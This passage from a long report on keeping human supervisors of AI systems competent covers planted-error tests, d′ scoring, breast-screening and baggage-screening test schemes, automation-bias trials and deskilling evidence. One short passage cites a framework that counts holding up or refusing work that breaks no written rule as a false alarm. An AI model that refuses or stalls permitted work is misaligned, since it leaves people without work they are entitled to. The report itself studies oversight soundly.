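Doctor C, who checks nothing, gets a higher percentage of the inbox correct than doctor A, who catches most of the errors. This happens because correct drafts are so common that the score depends almost entirely on leaving them unchanged.

The last column includes a correction because a rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make d′ infinite. The usual correction, which Sterchi and colleagues use, adds one half to the number of hits or false alarms and one to the number of drafts it is divided by. Doctor A's hit rate becomes 14.5/21. Doctor C's 0.27 comes entirely from the correction, since someone who never objects hasn't told any drafts apart.

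But d′ can mislead too. Doctor B has the highest d′ but misses 12 of the 20 errors. Sterchi and colleagues also found that d′ depends more on the threshold than the theory assumes. When they told screeners to clear a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless, hits on familiar items rose from 79% to 90% and false alarms from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, so by that measure they seemed to get worse.

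They therefore recommend calculating a second measure as well:

dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)], with s = 0.5.

The measure dₐ gives false alarms less weight than d′ does. With the same correction, doctor A scores 1.26 on dₐ and doctor B scores 1.12, which reverses their order on d′. The value of s comes from baggage X-rays and may not suit patient messages. A clinic would do better to set a minimum hit rate and a maximum false-alarm rate, and use d′ only to compare doctors with similar false-alarm rates.

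### Why 20 errors are too few for a firm pass mark

The doctor caught 14 of the 20 errors, so the 95% interval for her long-run hit rate on such errors is about 48% to 85%. The interval for her false-alarm rate is about 7% to 29%.

If the clinic sets the pass mark at 14, a doctor whose true rate of catching these errors is only 60% has a one in four chance of passing, and one whose true rate is 80% has about a 9% chance of failing. The clinic can be reasonably sure that a doctor catches at least 70% of these errors only if she catches about 18 of the 20 in the test.

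Criteria that demand perfection are even harder to verify. A doctor who spots all ten emergencies planted in a test could still have a true hit rate as low as 72%.

If a supervisor caught 70 of 100 seeded errors, the confidence interval for their hit rate would run from about 60% to 78%. With the same mix of drafts, a test of that size would require reviewing 300 drafts, or five full days' messages. The clinic could spread these over a year and combine the results. Until then, it could retest anyone with a middling score and act immediately only on a very low one.

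A small test is more useful for judging a group than for judging one person. Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a trial in which each doctor would assess six cases with advice from a language model, with errors planted in the advice for three of them. Three errors are too few to judge one doctor, but they planned to show 25 doctors the planted errors and another 25 the same six cases without them. The second group would show how often doctors get these cases wrong without the planted errors. A clinic with ten doctors could run a smaller version to learn whether its way of working is safe, even if it can't yet rank individual doctors.

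### From the test to the inbox

Suppose the doctor's true hit rate is 70%, her true false-alarm rate is 15%, and 4% of the system's drafts contain a serious error. Out of 1,000 drafts, 40 contain an error. She catches 28 of these, and the other 12 go out to patients. She also changes 144 of the 960 correct drafts.

About five in six of the supervisor's changes are unnecessary. At 90 seconds each, the unnecessary changes take her more than three and a half hours over nearly 17 working days, which may be reasonable for stopping 28 serious errors. These changes do more harm if they make correct advice worse, and this becomes a serious problem when the system is more accurate than she is.

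But she will probably miss more than 12, because errors are much rarer in her inbox than in the test. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening, reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. At the lower rate, they are less willing to say that a target is present, decide sooner that there is none, and look at fewer objects in each image.

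The doctor may become more reluctant to object, so that her false-alarm rate drops from 15% to 5%. If her d′ stays at 1.56, her hit rate falls from 70% to 47%, and 21 of the 40 errors reach patients instead of 12. If dₐ stays constant instead, her hit rate falls to 59% and about 16 errors reach patients. Either way, the test has overstated how well she protects patients, although her ability hasn't changed.

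Checking less when errors are rare can be rational. *Counting the Bandages* assumes that looking up a figure takes 3 minutes and that an undetected error wastes 10 hours. Checking all nine figures in a brief then takes 27 minutes and saves time only if more than 4.5% of the briefs contain an error. A doctor who skips checks at an error rate of 4% may be following the same logic without noticing that a missed blood clot does far more harm than ten lost hours.

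A test in which errors are more common than in real work could still rank people correctly. *XRIndex*, which presents a short questionnaire for selecting baggage screeners, cites experiments in which the rarity of targets changed people's speed and their threshold for reporting a target, but not their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′). The evidence is mixed, and a clinic that wants a realistic hit rate has to make errors rare in the test as well. If 4% of drafts contain an error, a test with 20 errors requires 500 drafts, which is more than eight days' work.

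### Test sets for breast-screening readers

The rarity of cancer made it slow to assess mammogram readers long before AI. According to *Look how far we have come*, an article on training these readers, only about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened in high-income countries have cancer. It can therefore take several years of live results to judge one reader against national standards.

The United Kingdom introduced a test scheme called PERFORMS in 1991. All breast-screening readers in the country must take part, according to an abstract in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023), and they receive a set of 60 difficult cases twice a year. They read the images in their usual workplace. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists with over 20 years of experience help to choose the cases and mark each cancer using the biopsy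 report. A biopsy is a much firmer reference than agreement between two physicians about a draft reply.

The scheme's organisers flag readers who score far below most of their colleagues, then review their practice or offer them training. Because there is no fixed pass mark, the organisers don't have to decide what hit rate is good enough, but they would flag nobody if every reader missed the same cancers.

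PERFORMS scores only weakly predict how many cancers readers find in live work. Among 452 readers in England, the detection rate in the test had a correlation of 0.18 with the rate in practice, where 1 would be a perfect match. Test results therefore accounted for about 3% of the differences between readers' detection rates in practice. The symposium abstract's claim that PERFORMS accurately reflects live work seems too strong, but the scheme does pick out some weaker readers. Those it had flagged at least once found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in practice, compared with 7.9 for the rest.

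An American study by Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, helps to explain when such tests work. In the study, 83 radiologists each read one of four sets of 109 mammograms, and 48 of them later read a fifth set. The sets contained either 15 or 30 cancers and differed in how hard the cancers were to see. Sensitivity in the test was the share of women needing follow-up whom the radiologist recalled. For sets with few, difficult cancers, it correlated at 0.46 with sensitivity in practice. For sets with 30 cancers, the correlation was close to zero.

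The clinic's batch, with errors in a third of its drafts, looks more like the sets with 30 cancers. To match the sets with 15, the clinic would have to mix its 20 errors among about 145 drafts, or nearly two and a half days' messages. That seems worth doing if the result determines whether someone may supervise the system.

These low correlations probably make the tests look worse than they are. The radiologists whose live sensitivity Miglioretti and colleagues could estimate for the first four sets had read an average of only 26 mammograms with cancer in three years. With so few cancers, luck strongly affects the live figure, so even a perfect test couldn't match it closely.

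Test scores shouldn't be used to predict what share of cases a person will catch in practice. *Screening mammography* (2013) found reasonable agreement between test and clinical reading, but warned that people may detect more under test conditions. In the American study, average sensitivity was instead lower in the tests (69%) than in practice (87%), where the cases were different and the definition of a correct recall was narrower.

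Qenam, Li and colleagues followed 41 Australian breast-screen readers for two years after their first test (*Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, 2024). Readers with higher sensitivity in the test tended to have a larger rise in the number of cancers they later found in practice (a correlation of 0.69). But the readers who improved had started with lower detection rates than those who declined, so some of the change may be regression to the mean. Those who improved also raised more false alarms in the test, which is another reason to record false alarms as well as sensitivity.

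### False threats in airport baggage

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. A method called threat image projection inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets frequent feedback on whether she spotted the threats, and the airport records the share she spotted.

Under EU rules, many airports set a minimum hit rate for X-ray baggage screeners (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A screener who falls below it must take further training and pass an image test before returning to work. EU aviation law therefore ties the right to do the job to measured performance, which the AI Act doesn't do for people who supervise AI systems.

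Their study also shows a weakness of the method, which is that projected threats can look unrealistic. At one European airport, screeners had caught 88% of the projected threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of these images, they judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those projected onto bags.

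Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate on projected threats probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. It still seems useful for comparing screeners, since those who do well on projected threats also do better in a certification test. But the hit rate ignores false alarms, so an airport has to check separately for screeners who send too many bags to be searched.

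A clinic could use the method by placing two drafts a week, each with a planted error, in the doctor's ordinary inbox. This would test her on about 100 errors a year, but they would be rare enough that she'd have little reason to change how she works. The software would have to block these drafts from reaching patients and show her the error as soon as she pressed send.

AESIA, the Spanish AI agency, would restrict deliberate errors to test environments because someone might act on one. For written replies, blocking the drafts that contain these errors from being sent removes most of this danger, but a nurse could still read a draft and phone the patient. I would not put deliberate errors into live work on insulin doses.

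### When experts disagree about the right answer

All of this depends on someone knowing which outputs are wrong. Good teachers often differ by a mark or two on an essay, so the clinic's rule of dropping disputed items would leave few essays to test with. A school can instead have several teachers grade each essay and plant as errors only marks well outside their range. If five teachers give an essay between 12 and 15 points out of 20, a mark of 7 is clearly wrong and can be used in the test, but 11 is too close to their range.

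Fairness is harder to assess because people define it in different ways, and Langer and colleagues note that these definitions can't all be satisfied at the same time. Suppose that 20 of 100 families in one district need help from social services, and 10 of 100 in another. An AI system that identifies exactly these families is equally accurate in both districts, but it flags families in the first district twice as often. If a supervisor overrides it to make the rates equal, the decisions become fairer by one definition and less fair by another, so an assessor can't score the override as a hit or a false alarm without first choosing a definition.

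Social services can still test part of this skill. If the agency forbids using nationality as a reason for an investigation, it can plant a recommendation that relies on nationality, which the supervisor should reject. It can also show her the same family's file twice, some weeks apart, with only the name changed. If she accepts the system's high risk score once and rejects it the other time, she has been inconsistent, whichever answer is right. The second test doesn't catch someone who is unfair to everybody in the same way.

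*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* treats it as a false alarm if someone holds up, refuses or cancels work that breaks no written rule. It says that someone who objects to such work should raise the matter with the person whose decision it is. That is reasonable for an assistant, but a supervisor whose job is to protect families' rights may need more freedom. The agency could at least accept a well-reasoned referral as a correct answer.

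Some unfairness only shows up across many cases. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something to monitor across many decisions. The agency should therefore test the analyst who watches the system's overall performance, and could use a table of several hundred past decisions with a disparity planted in it. The agency should also record which kind of unfairness it tested, because someone who finds one kind may miss another.

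### Cost and deception

At the invented clinic, two physicians might each spend three hours reviewing the 60 drafts for a test, and preparing the seeds might take another five hours in total. If ten doctors then spend 90 minutes each on the test, it uses 26 hours of medical time, which is a lot for a small practice. Clinics that use the same system could share a set of drafts, as breast-screening centres do, although they'd have to replace the drafts before the answers became widely known.

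Supervisors may also have to be tested again whenever the system changes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) studied people who check whether two faces matched by software belong to the same person. At its strictest setting, the software made fewer false matches, but the reviewers' detection rate for these fell by more than half compared with lower settings. The detection rate also varied between programs that were about equally accurate. A hospital may therefore have to retest its supervisors even when it installs a better version of its software and fewer errors reach them.

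Full tests are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for people who supervise systems whose errors could seriously hurt someone. A checklist is enough for someone who supervises a system that suggests titles for lesson plans.

Hiding errors in people's work is also a form of deception, and staff may resent it. But an employer can tell staff about the test without telling them where the errors are. Miglioretti and colleagues told their radiologists that the sets contained more cancers than usual, but not how many. The clinic could tell its doctors that it will plant errors, show each doctor her results and respond to a first poor score with training. If it punishes doctors for single misses, they will have good reason to change every draft that looks slightly odd, and the false-alarm rate will rise.

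Telling people that some drafts contain planted errors probably inflates their scores a little, because they look harder for errors. Secret testing would avoid this only until one doctor discovered that an error had been planted and told her colleagues.

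## How to train supervisors and keep them competent

There is almost no direct evidence that training helps supervisors catch an AI system's errors. Practising on the system's own failures, with immediate feedback, looks more promising than a general course, but most of the evidence for it comes from other kinds of work. Competence can also decline after training. Supervisors may lose skill at tasks they now leave to the system, they get tired, and an update can suddenly make what they know about the system wrong.

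### What training changes

A course might make a supervisor better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, or only more suspicious of all of them. To find out which, researchers have to count both the wrong outputs that supervisors catch and the right ones they mistakenly flag, and compare people who took the course with people who didn't.

Three randomised trials led from Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan come closest to testing this, but every physician in them had already taken a course.

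The first, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. Its 58 physicians had 75 minutes for up to six written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4o as well as the usual resources scored 71.4% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for the others. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

According to the university, LUMS, the course lasted 20 hours and covered how to recognise when the AI is wrong. GPT-4o alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, but the physicians did better than the model in 31% of cases. In those cases, according to Qazi, who led the trial, the model seems to have missed red flags and contextual factors, which a supervisor is there to notice.

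The paper concludes that its result underlines the need for AI education, but the result can't show this because the physicians without GPT-4o had taken the same course. A similar American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found almost no benefit from access to a language model (a median score of 76% with it and 74% without). The difference between the two trials may not be due to the course, because the American physicians had much less room to improve than those in the first trial, who started at 43%.

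The second Pakistani trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, tested the effect of wrong AI advice. Its 44 physicians had also completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which included critical evaluation of AI output. They worked through six cases and could consult GPT-4o's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the advice on three of the cases. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

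In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received flawed advice reached 76% accuracy on the diagnosis they thought most likely, compared with 90% for the others. The advice contained errors in only half of the cases. If both groups did equally well on the other half, accuracy on the flawed cases was about 28 points lower for the physicians who received the flawed advice.

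Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so it does not measure the effect of the training. These physicians might have done worse without it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give the course to a randomly chosen half of the physicians and then show flawed advice to all of them.

Until someone does, requiring a general course means committing many hours to training that may not help. For the ten doctors in the invented clinic, 20 hours each comes to 200 hours, nearly eight times as long as it would take to test them all on drafts with planted errors. A short introduction to AI is still worth having, because a doctor who has never heard that a fluent draft can be wrong has no reason to check it.

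### Accuracy cues

The third trial kept the same training but changed what the physicians saw on the screen (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Seventy-two physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a score for its advice on each case, with a red, orange or green light.

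The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. According to Syfrah (2026), which reproduces the trial's registry entry, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. For example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light would be red if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the clearest benefit in the three trials for people who receive unreliable advice, but it doesn't show that the physicians became better at judging the advice. Three other AI systems had already done part of the checking, and the cues showed the physicians where to look. Without the cues, they might do no better than before.

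The trial may also overstate how well the lights would work in practice. The researchers planted the errors, and an independent model has a good chance of disagreeing with a planted error. But language models sometimes make the same mistake, and then the light could be green when the advice is wrong. The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped.

A clinic that adds such a light gives its doctors a second system to supervise. Suppose 40 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and the light turns red for 30 of them. The other ten get a reassuring colour, which gives the doctor one more reason to send them. She needs to know how often the light misses serious errors and which kinds it misses. The clinic can find out by testing the light on old drafts whose errors it already knows.

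### Deciding before seeing the system's answer

Many researchers advise supervisors to form their own answer before seeing the AI's. This advice has support from the earlier finding that physicians deferred more to a skin-disease tool when they saw its answer first, but an experiment published in November 2026 doesn't support it.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Half saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others classified the recording first, then saw the answer and could change their classification.

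The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its accuracy fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that, and zero on the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture of the heartbeat also came from different recordings, a further sign that something was broken.

Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also their hit rate for that block. Participants who saw the AI's answer first did somewhat better in that block (65%) than those who decided for themselves before seeing it (52%).

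The participants who decided first didn't lack skill. Their unassisted classifications were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, but they gave up correct answers after the AI disagreed with them. Their confidence in their first answers also fell over the experiment, and it fell earlier than their trust in the system did. Schlicker and colleagues cautiously suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves when they should have doubted the AI.

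After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system was failing, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes. A hospital therefore can't count on its clinicians to notice when a system deteriorates, and someone who sees the results of many cases has to watch for that.

The experiment has limits. The system collapsed within 40 recordings, much faster than most real systems would, and the blocks always came in the same order. The mismatch between sound and picture makes the last block hard to interpret. Participants also had nothing to consult when they disagreed with the AI, whereas a doctor answering inbox messages can open the record or phone the patient. Deciding first may work better if every disagreement leads to a further check, but this experiment didn't test that.

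Prompts meant to make people think vary in their effects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) had people judge AI-generated plans and drafts for five writing projects, three of which contained errors. People prompted about assumptions judged them most accurately, while those given a "what if" prompt did worse than people given no prompt.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a more elaborate arrangement in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assess the case independently, and the AI then writes a synthesis of the two assessments. The clinician cannot overlook a disagreement that the synthesis spells out, but someone has to check the synthesis because it is also AI output.

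Deciding first also gives the supervisor a little practice without AI on every case. If the software stores her first answers and the organisation later learns the right ones, it can see how well she works alone without setting a separate test. A breast-screening centre usually learns the right answers from biopsies and follow-up, but a clinic that answers messages mostly doesn't.

### Practice on real failures with feedback

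In ordinary work, supervisors rarely learn what they missed. A patient who received bad advice about a sore elbow may see another doctor, and the doctor who sent the advice never hears of it. That doctor can send replies for years without getting better at catching such errors.

Feedback seems to help people decide how far to rely on a system. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question, and within a few rounds they adjusted their reliance to the language model's accuracy. They may not have responded to subtler signs. Feedback is often missing in real life, so the researchers ran a second experiment to test their expectation that people would adjust less without it.

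These people learned how much to trust a model overall. A supervisor also has to learn which of its outputs to distrust. The closest existing example of such training is in airport screening, where screeners get immediate feedback on projected threats. But as described earlier, screeners caught far fewer new items than familiar ones, so training supervisors on some kinds of errors may do little to help them catch others.

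Medical education has mostly proposals and pilots. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recommends simulation and describes sessions in which senior radiology residents present interpretation errors to junior ones. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. The paper notes that researchers have done little to measure automation bias in students at this stage. Beginners may also struggle to judge advice on diseases they have not yet studied.

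None of these studies randomly assigned working professionals to practise on a system's real failures and then measured how many new failures they caught. Such a trial would be quite cheap. A hospital group could give half of its doctors a monthly practice session and the others a lecture of the same length, then compare their hit and false-alarm rates on new drafts after six months.

Without waiting for the result, the clinic could have the doctor spend half an hour a month on 12 old drafts, four of them with errors that the system really made. She would decide whether to send, correct or delete each draft, then see at once whether she was right and where the evidence was. The sound drafts matter as much as the faulty ones, because without them she would learn to object to everything. The clinic should test her on different errors, or it will only measure how well she remembers the exercises.

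### Does using AI erode the skills supervisors need?

A supervisor who stops doing the work herself may become worse at it, and then at noticing the system's mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, during which AI software can mark possible polyps on the screen while the doctor looks. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma.

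In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software and the three months after. According to Sánchez, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

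This was not a randomised trial, and Sánchez notes that time trends, the season or a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop. For instance, if doctors tended to switch the software on for patients they thought likely to have polyps, the patients examined without it would have fewer adenomas to find. The drop remained after the study adjusted for several factors.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

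| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Their detection rate afterwards still looks higher than at the start, but their patients in the last phase were older and more often had symptoms. After adjustment for such differences, the rate was no higher than at the start. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. Six of the 13 doctors did worse after AI than before it, and five did better.

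The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Using AI in some examinations may make doctors less attentive in the rest, and this effect may disappear once they stop using AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A habit like this would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

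The Norwegian trial also gives some idea of the size of any lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate for adenomas, 0.69, falls below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely. But the Norwegian figures include only polyps of 5 mm or more, so they wouldn't show a loss of skill in finding smaller ones. This matters because in an earlier trial that Sánchez describes, the software mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, many of them no larger than 5 mm.

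A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, is also reassuring. According to Pedersen and colleagues' summary, detection without AI held steady over three years after the software arrived. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas improved faster than before, and weaker ones did not change significantly. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from the software.

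Deskilling is therefore a plausible risk of unknown size, and it may last only as long as people keep using the system. In a hospital that uses AI every day, doctors would still have to work alone with weakened skills if the system failed without warning. None of the three studies measured how many of the software's errors the doctors caught, so the effect on supervision is unknown.

### Trainees who start with AI

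A trainee doctor who has worked with AI from the first day may never acquire a skill that an experienced doctor can lose and perhaps recover. She may not notice, because her results look good as long as the system works. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* raises this possibility, largely by analogy with autopilots and other automation.

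The Norwegian trial found no sign that AI held back its less experienced doctors, but it doesn't settle the question because none of its doctors had learned with AI from the beginning. The less experienced ones had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study and then about 100 more before they got the software.

It does cite a study in which trainees needed about 325 colonoscopies in male patients or 539 in female patients to reach an adequate adenoma detection rate. A hospital could require trainees to reach the normal standard without AI before they supervise it. This would delay AI's help to beginners, who gained the most from it in Norway. An experienced doctor in the room during the unassisted period would limit the harm to patients.

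*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most vulnerable to automation bias. It recommends teaching them early about the limits of AI and following up with them afterwards. Neither measure replaces practice, because a junior doctor who has never answered a patient's message without an AI draft can know that drafts leave things out but not know what a complete answer would contain.

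### Fatigue and rotation

Even a well-trained supervisor can't stay alert for hours. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a research review, reports that people who monitor automated systems get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable events the longer they watch. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and their shift is nearly over.

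Breaks and rotation should help with tiredness, but they do less about the complacency that comes from supervising a reliable system. A doctor who returns from a break still expects the AI's next draft to be fine. Occasionally planting errors in the drafts may work better against complacency, because she will remember a recent draft that was wrong.

Rotation also has a drawback, because someone who supervises a system one day a month may forget where it fails or miss the message about last week's update. The clinic would probably do better to split the doctor's 90 minutes into a morning and an afternoon session than to share the inbox among many colleagues who each know the system only slightly. Two sessions would also let her see urgent messages sooner.

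### When an update makes old knowledge wrong

System knowledge can become outdated quickly. The first two Pakistani trials used GPT-4o and the third used ChatGPT-5.1, so physicians who had learned GPT-4o's weaknesses in 2025 would have had to start again with the new model in 2026.

An update can make the system more accurate and still result in more errors reaching patients. Suppose the clinic's old system makes 40 serious errors in 1,000 drafts, 30 of them because it has no access to letters from other hospitals. The doctor knows this and catches 80% of those errors, but only 30% of the rest. She therefore catches 27 of the 40 errors, and the other 13 reach patients.

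The new version reads the letters and makes only 25 errors. Five are still due to missing letters, and the other 20 are doses taken from outdated letters. The doctor doesn't know about this second fault and catches only 30% of the errors it causes, or six. She also catches four of the other five, so 15 errors now reach patients. If a briefing and some practice raised her hit rate for outdated doses to 80%, only five errors would reach patients.

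The numbers are invented, but in the face-matching study described earlier, reviewers also caught a smaller share of the software's errors when it made fewer. Providers can also update many AI systems without notice, because the systems run on the providers' servers. A clinic should ask for a contract that requires notice of each new version, a description of what changed, and some way to delay the update until its doctors are ready.

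### A maintenance procedure

The clinic could combine these measures as follows. The intervals and amounts are judgements, since nobody has tested a full programme like this.

| Part | What the clinic does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without AI | Each doctor answers one day's messages every two weeks with the drafts switched off | Reason for concern from Poland; no test of the remedy |
| Practice on failures | Half an hour a month on old drafts, with immediate feedback | Indirect, from airport screening and an experiment on trust |
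| Rotation and breaks | Two shorter sessions a day instead of one long one | Good evidence that attention declines; none on this schedule |
| Planted errors in live work | Two a week, which the software blocks from being sent | Established practice in airports; untested for messages |
| Retesting | After three months, then twice a year, and after long absences | Borrowed from breast screening |
| Retraining after updates | Comparison of versions, briefing and a short test before launch | Indirect, from the face-matching study |
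| Watching the system | One named person reviews error reports and a sample of drafts every month | Few participants noticed the failing heart-sound system |

**Practice without AI** takes little time here. If a draft saves about 20 seconds per reply, as in the New York study, answering 60 messages in a day without drafts takes an extra 20 minutes, which adds up to about nine hours a year. Including the monthly practice sessions and two 90-minute tests, each doctor would spend about 18 hours a year, slightly less than the 20-hour course in the first two Pakistani trials.

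Where AI clearly helps patients, it is harder to justify having doctors practise without it on real cases. In the earlier trial that Sánchez describes, the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. Switching it off for practice might leave about 14 more patients in every 100 with an undetected adenoma. A hospital could instead have doctors practise on recorded examinations, or have them inspect each section of the bowel without the software before turning it on.

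**Retesting intervals** have little scientific basis. Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians work without AI, but calls this a research question because nobody knows how often to hold the audits or how small a decline they could detect. The decline in Poland appeared within three months of the software's arrival, which is a reason to test early. Testing twice a year after that would match the British scheme for breast-screening readers.

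Results from ordinary work are a poor substitute for a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop like the Polish one, a hospital would need roughly 800 examinations done without AI before introducing it and another 800 after. The Polish doctors did about 40 each in the before period. A hospital can therefore use ordinary results to monitor a large department, but not a single doctor.

Planted errors have the same problem on a smaller scale. If each doctor gets two a week, that is about 26 a quarter, which is too few to tell whether one doctor's hit rate has fallen from 70% to 60%. Across all ten doctors, the clinic would have 260 and would detect a fall of that size in the overall hit rate more often than not.

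After an update, the person who watches the system should run about a hundred old messages through both versions and compare the drafts. This takes a day or two and shows which errors have gone and which are new. The clinic then adds the new errors to its list, gives the doctors a one-page briefing with real examples, and tests them on a few drafts that contain those errors. Until the doctors pass, the clinic could keep the old version or have a second person check any draft that gives medical advice.

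The response to a poor test result should depend on the kind of error and how many people make it. If a doctor misses outdated doses but spots every emergency, she can keep answering messages while a pharmacist checks the doses, and she can practise on that kind of error until she passes a new test. If most of the doctors miss the same error, the clinic should check whether the screen, the schedule or the briefing is the cause before sending them back for training.

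## What clinical deployments show about supervision

Clinical deployments provide fairly good evidence on how to get clinicians to pay attention to an AI system's output, but much less on whether clinicians judge that output correctly, because few studies have measured it. The deployments covered here use one of four arrangements: an AI system checks the clinician, a doctor approves the AI system's work, software decides how many specialists look at a case, or doctors review less as the system builds a track record.

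### Kenya: an AI system that checks the clinician

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes independently after three years of medical training and a one-year supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and returns comments on them. The officer makes every decision, including which comments to follow, so she supervises the system that checks her work.

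In the 2024 version, officers had to click a button to get comments. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which officers had done so. In 62% of them, the officers changed nothing. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%). Officers followed it fully in 25 of these, partly in 42 and not at all in 48 (about 42%). Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

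Officers needed local knowledge to spot some of the mistakes. The system read "FGC", short for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. An officer who works there is well placed to reject that warning, perhaps better placed than a specialist from a coastal city.

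Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 consultations and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice had been harmful by the team's standard, the chance of finding none in 100 would be well under one in a thousand, so the two groups probably judged harm differently or reviewed different kinds of cases. A clinic that audits its own system should have outsiders review some of the same cases.

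### What had to change before staff acted on alerts

In January 2025, Penda introduced a version that checks the notes automatically. A green tick means no concern, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red pop-up warns of a serious problem. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but she doesn't have to change her decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinical officers who saw the AI system's output with 49 for whom it ran in the background and showed nothing. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

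At the start, this share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so officers who could see the alerts hardly did better than those who couldn't. Penda reviewed the red alerts and found most of them sound. It made several changes, some during testing and others after launch:

- **Timing.** In early tests, the alert appeared when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Penda moved the check to the moment she finishes a section of the notes.
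- **Speed.** Staff who watched officers at work found that the comments came too late to be useful. Engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.
- **Number of alerts.** The system gave too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold.
- **The green tick.** Without it, officers waited in case an alert was on its way.
- **Order of work.** Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines. Coaches taught them to write during the visit.
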